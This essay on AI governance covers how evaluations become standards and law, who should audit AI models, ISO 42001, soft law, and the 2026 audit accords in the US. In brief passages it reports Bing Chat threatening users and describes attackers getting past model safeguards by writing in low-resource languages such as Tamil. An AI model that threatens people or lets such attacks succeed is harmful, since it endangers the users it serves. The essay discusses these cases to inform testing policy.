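This evidence is second-hand. The discussion was anonymous, and Tanner and colleagues don't name the Chinese law. California also had its own report, so it is hard to tell how much the International AI Safety Report added there.

Even so, this is the sort of influence one would expect if the case for neutrality is right. California and China would have been unlikely to adopt the same recommendations, but both could use the same assessment to write their own rules. Participants also partly credited the safety report and the UN panel's report with growing agreement between international forums about which risks matter.

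When a legislature uses risk categories to decide what companies must report, incidents that fit none of the categories can go uncounted.

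## From evidence to standards, evaluation and law

Risk categories define what a company should report, but someone still has to work out how to test an AI system, who should run the tests and what happens if the system does badly. Tiedrich discussed these questions in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at the launch panel, the evening session and a late-morning discussion of AI agents in government. The transcript of the late-morning discussion is in Digital Watch's *Agents of Change AI for Government Services & Climate Resilience* (2026).

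She gave much the same account each time. Researchers develop the science, which informs standards and evaluations. Somebody carries out the evaluations, and each government decides whether to make any of this compulsory.

### Turning research into tests and tools

Designing a test is difficult even when the science is good. On the launch panel, Beaumont said that a model gets different results if testers let it use more tokens, the fragments of text in which it works through a problem. An evaluator who allows too few tokens will therefore underrate the model. Solving a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which a model looks for a hidden piece of text, is weak evidence that it could break into a whole company. Beaumont's institute was also supplementing these puzzles with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks.

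Few organisations can do this sort of work themselves. Tiedrich told the panel that she talks to many nonprofits and small and medium-sized businesses. She said they accept that "you have to start with the science", but they have no scientific staff and need "the tooling" to put that science into practice. She asked Teo, the Singaporean minister, how governments could help.

Teo compared AI to an IKEA sofa. The shop promises that somebody has already jumped on it 25,000 times, so parents needn't test it before their children use it. She said people who buy AI tools can't impose safety conditions either, so policymakers must decide where to make requirements mandatory. She also mentioned insurance schemes as a possible incentive for developers, and said releasing imperfect testing toolkits now and improving them was more pragmatic than having none.

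Tiedrich drew a comparison with medicine. "We don't always understand how the medicine works," she said, but we have assurance that what a doctor prescribes will work well.

That is what a small business wants from AI, but the comparison is in some tension with her view that regulation can come later. Patients can rely on medicines largely because the law stops companies from selling them until a regulator has reviewed the trials. Regulators also approve a medicine for particular conditions, and the manufacturer can't freely change the formula afterwards. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer may update it often. Sachin Kakkar of Google said in the evening session that, for this reason, a one-time audit or certificate may not work and AI needs continuous checking.

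Britain's AI Security Institute has already built Inspect, a free, open-source framework for running evaluations, which Beaumont said companies and governments use extensively. It helps people who already know how to evaluate a model, so it would be of little use to a charity with no engineers. In the session on agents, Mike Haley of the software company Autodesk described a simpler tool. Each AI feature in Autodesk's products has a "transparency card", modelled on food nutrition labels, which lists the type of model, its training data, its accuracy and any known bias. The charity could read the card, but Autodesk fills it in, so customers must either trust the company or find somebody to check.

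### Who should evaluate AI

Near the end of the launch panel, Tiedrich asked whether the panellists expected governments to be the evaluators, or a system "more like we have with accounting", with certified third-party auditors. Digital Watch's transcript attributes the question to Beaumont, but the speaker addresses "Adam" and then promises to take audience questions, so it was clearly Tiedrich.

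Beaumont said he would love to see a wide range of independent third-party evaluators, because there aren't enough safety researchers to do all the work in one place. Asked directly, he said "all of the above", naming governments, industry, researchers and civil society, with some responsibility for individuals too. He suggested limited pilots, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision.

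Nelson also declined to pick one, saying that evaluation was just getting started and people should try many approaches. But she worried that everybody would end up running a different kind of evaluation, and she wanted researchers to settle on a few methods, "something closer to a standard". She also wanted public money for the work, on the model of the Human Genome Project, which in its early years spent about 3% of its research budget on studying the potential harms of genetics.

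Teo talked about which dangers to tackle first and wondered whether watermarking was the right way to deal with AI-generated images. Bengio proposed the policy options.

Tiedrich did not give her own answer, but her accounting example shows why the choice is hard. Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed, profession-wide rules, and they can lose their licences for approving false accounts. AI auditors don't yet have comparable rules, so two competent firms could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The company under audit also usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

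Government evaluators don't depend on the companies for fees, and they may know things about weapons or hacking that private firms don't. But they need skilled staff, and they need the developer's permission to test a model unless the law gives them access. Governments will probably test for the most serious dangers, while private auditors check more routine matters.

The argument for outside evaluation is strong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the state report that informed SB 53, recommends trusting experts but verifying their claims through third-party evaluation. Its example is the energy industry, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change.

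### Standards across borders

Tiedrich hopes that international standards will supply the shared rules. In the evening session, she called ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, "a good start" and said the work had to go faster. ISO 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for it and how to assess its risks. A company can follow it and still release a model that fails a safety test, because the standard covers the company's procedures and doesn't set a pass mark for models.

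She also described a project at NIST, her former employer, to write a "zero draft". NIST collects comments from interested parties and writes a preliminary text that it can submit to the ISO process. This should save time, since the international committee can start from an existing draft. Her third example was the Hiroshima AI process, begun by the G7 group of rich democracies. It has produced a voluntary code of conduct and a framework for companies to report how they follow it. She called efforts like this "pre-standards" work, in which people from different regions can cooperate before a formal standard exists.

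Tiedrich wants common standards so that companies can sell responsible technology in many countries. She also wants local adaptation. These aims conflict if every country writes its own test, because developers then have to pass dozens of tests and buyers can't compare the results. One solution is for countries to agree on how many questions a test needs and how to score the answers, while local experts write the questions.

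Kakkar's example of local content was Google's IndicGenBench, which tests language models in 29 Indian languages written in 12 scripts. Testing in many languages also matters for security. Another panellist, apparently Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft although Digital Watch's transcript gives a different name, explained that attackers can get round a model's safeguards by writing in a language it handles poorly, such as Tamil. They can do this as easily from Canada as from Chennai, so a developer that tests its safeguards only in English leaves users everywhere less safe.

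Local tests also need local data. Drawing on her legal work, Tiedrich said that organisations keep data in different formats and have no standard contracts for exchanging it, nor anything like the Creative Commons licences people use to share writing and pictures. Each exchange therefore takes time and lawyers. She wanted voluntary arrangements to make these exchanges easier.

Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* counts more than 600 soft-law programmes on AI and more than 1,400 related standards, and argues that so many have become a burden on companies trying to comply. Developing standards faster, as Tiedrich proposes, could make this worse unless standards bodies also merge or drop some existing ones. Mueller and Yoo (2025), two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, are more hopeful. They concede that standards are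 no cure-all but think that well-designed institutions and government support can manage the difficulties.

### Hard law, soft law and the question of timing

Hard law means binding statutes and regulations. Soft law includes standards, guidelines and codes of conduct. Courts can't directly enforce soft law, but Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) points out that it can still create real obligations. For example, a large customer might refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't follow a standard. The "pacing problem" in the title arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through legislation.

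In her interview with The Regulatory Review, Tiedrich said that policymakers should consider both hard law and soft law. Soft law can usually adapt "more nimbly" to new developments. It can also help people carry out or interpret hard law. If a statute requires "reasonable" testing, a company, and later a judge, can use a technical standard to determine what reasonable testing involves.

The EU's AI Act shows what can happen when a law is passed before the technical standards it relies on are finished. Tiedrich praised the Act for matching its rules to the level of risk, but listed the unfinished standards among its problems. Some smaller businesses also found the Act too burdensome. When she spoke, the EU had proposed delaying parts of it. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August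 2028.

That experience supports her answer nine days after the interview, when the moderator of the evening session asked whether global standards and regulation might hinder innovation. She said that working out how to evaluate AI systems was "really key", and that the question of regulation comes "afterwards, once we know what it is". She worried about going "too quickly toward the regulation" because the technology moves so fast that "regulators don't necessarily know how to style the regulations to achieve the goal". Working "from the bottom up with the science", she said, would give countries a common technical framework, even if they then disagreed about whether to regulate.

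In the session on agents, she said regulation can "overlay" the evaluations, so the United States could leave the tests voluntary and Europe could make them compulsory while a company used the same tests in both places. She also spoke warmly of AI safety institutes (mistranscribed as "ACs"), which she described as "not hard regulation, binding regulation, but it's governments weighing in". She hoped that over the next three years the institutes would share information and make real progress on evaluation, including local versions of the tests.

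In the interview, she had also said that "time remains of the essence" because AI has developed far faster than the law. She was explaining why policymakers are in a hurry to get AI's benefits while reducing its risks, and she didn't say that new statutes were the way to do it. Her remark is consistent with her advice to wait before legislating if the urgency applies to the science and the standards, and she did say that work on standards must speed up.

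Tiedrich never said how good the evaluations must be before a government decides whether to regulate. Because models change every few months, there will always be a case for waiting until the tests improve. A policymaker who agreed that the matter was urgent could still wait for years by following her sequence strictly.

Some laws also don't depend on the science of evaluation. Singapore's law requiring online services to remove harmful images once notified can be enforced without testing the model that made them. The same is true of the American Take It Down Act, which Tiedrich cited without suggesting it had come too soon. She raised another example when she asked how to "allocate liability" when one company's AI agent calls on another's. Testing can help show which agent failed, but legislators, courts or the parties to a contract must decide who pays. Her argument for evaluation first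 is strongest for rules that require a model to be safe enough, because nobody can enforce those without a way to measure safety.

Srinivas Tallapragada of Salesforce, who sat on the same panel, suggested making rules easier to update so that governments needn't worry about getting everything right at first. This would weaken the case for delay, because a flawed first rule would do less damage. But rules that change easily would be harder on companies, which want clarity and predictability, as the moderator, Victoria Espinel, noted.

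### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on weak evidence may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Tiedrich's remarks about regulation focus on the danger of acting too soon.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more worried about waiting to regulate. They argue that demanding too much evidence first can make it harder to get, since companies hold a lot of the relevant information and may have no reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A law requiring such reports would have produced evidence, but a government that insisted on evidence first would never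 have passed it.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Some harms get less attention because they are harder to measure. A record of success can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. And the companies that regulation would affect do or fund much of the research. They compare today's calls for more evidence with those of earlier industries, quoting a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

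The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it provides little evidence of how often waiting is a mistake. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous cases because the dangers were real. A fair count would include false alarms and the rules that governments adopted because of them. The point about Bing Chat is stronger because it holds even if AI turns out to be fairly safe.

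One article they criticised, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, including Nelson and another of the report's senior advisers, Arvind Narayanan, answered much of the criticism. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty, and argued that policy can itself produce evidence. They said governments should encourage developers to test models before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms afterwards. They also called on governments to protect independent researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

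Casper and colleagues likewise want regulation to aim first at finding and studying risks, and they list 15 ways for governments to do this. Both they and the Bommasani group would support making companies disclose more. The two groups still differ over costly restrictions on dangers that nobody has yet observed. For these, the Bommasani group would want to know how much risk AI adds to existing technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* narrows this disagreement a little by accepting as evidence both harms that have already happened and the results of simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

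Tiedrich's order needs a small change to take account of this. She treats regulation as a decision for after the evaluations exist, but laws that give evaluators access to models, or make companies report incidents, help to create those evaluations and so belong at the start. Bommasani and the others also recommended "if-then" plans, in which governments agree in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. Such a plan would supply the stopping point that Tiedrich's account lacks, because a government would know which test result obliged it to act.

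### Outside audits in 2026

American policymakers have since begun to answer Tiedrich's question about who should evaluate AI, mostly favouring outside auditors. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The federal government has used soft law. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech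 Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

The timetable reverses part of Tiedrich's order. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, but the standards for their internal controls aren't due until January. A gap of a few weeks does little harm if the auditors spend it preparing. The more serious problem is that a standard for internal controls, like ISO 42001, may not specify how safe a model has to be.

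The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) notes that the administration, which took office promising to reduce AI oversight, issued an executive order in June creating the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models. If the accord becomes law, companies will have had some practice with audits before they face penalties, but auditors will still need an agreed way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.
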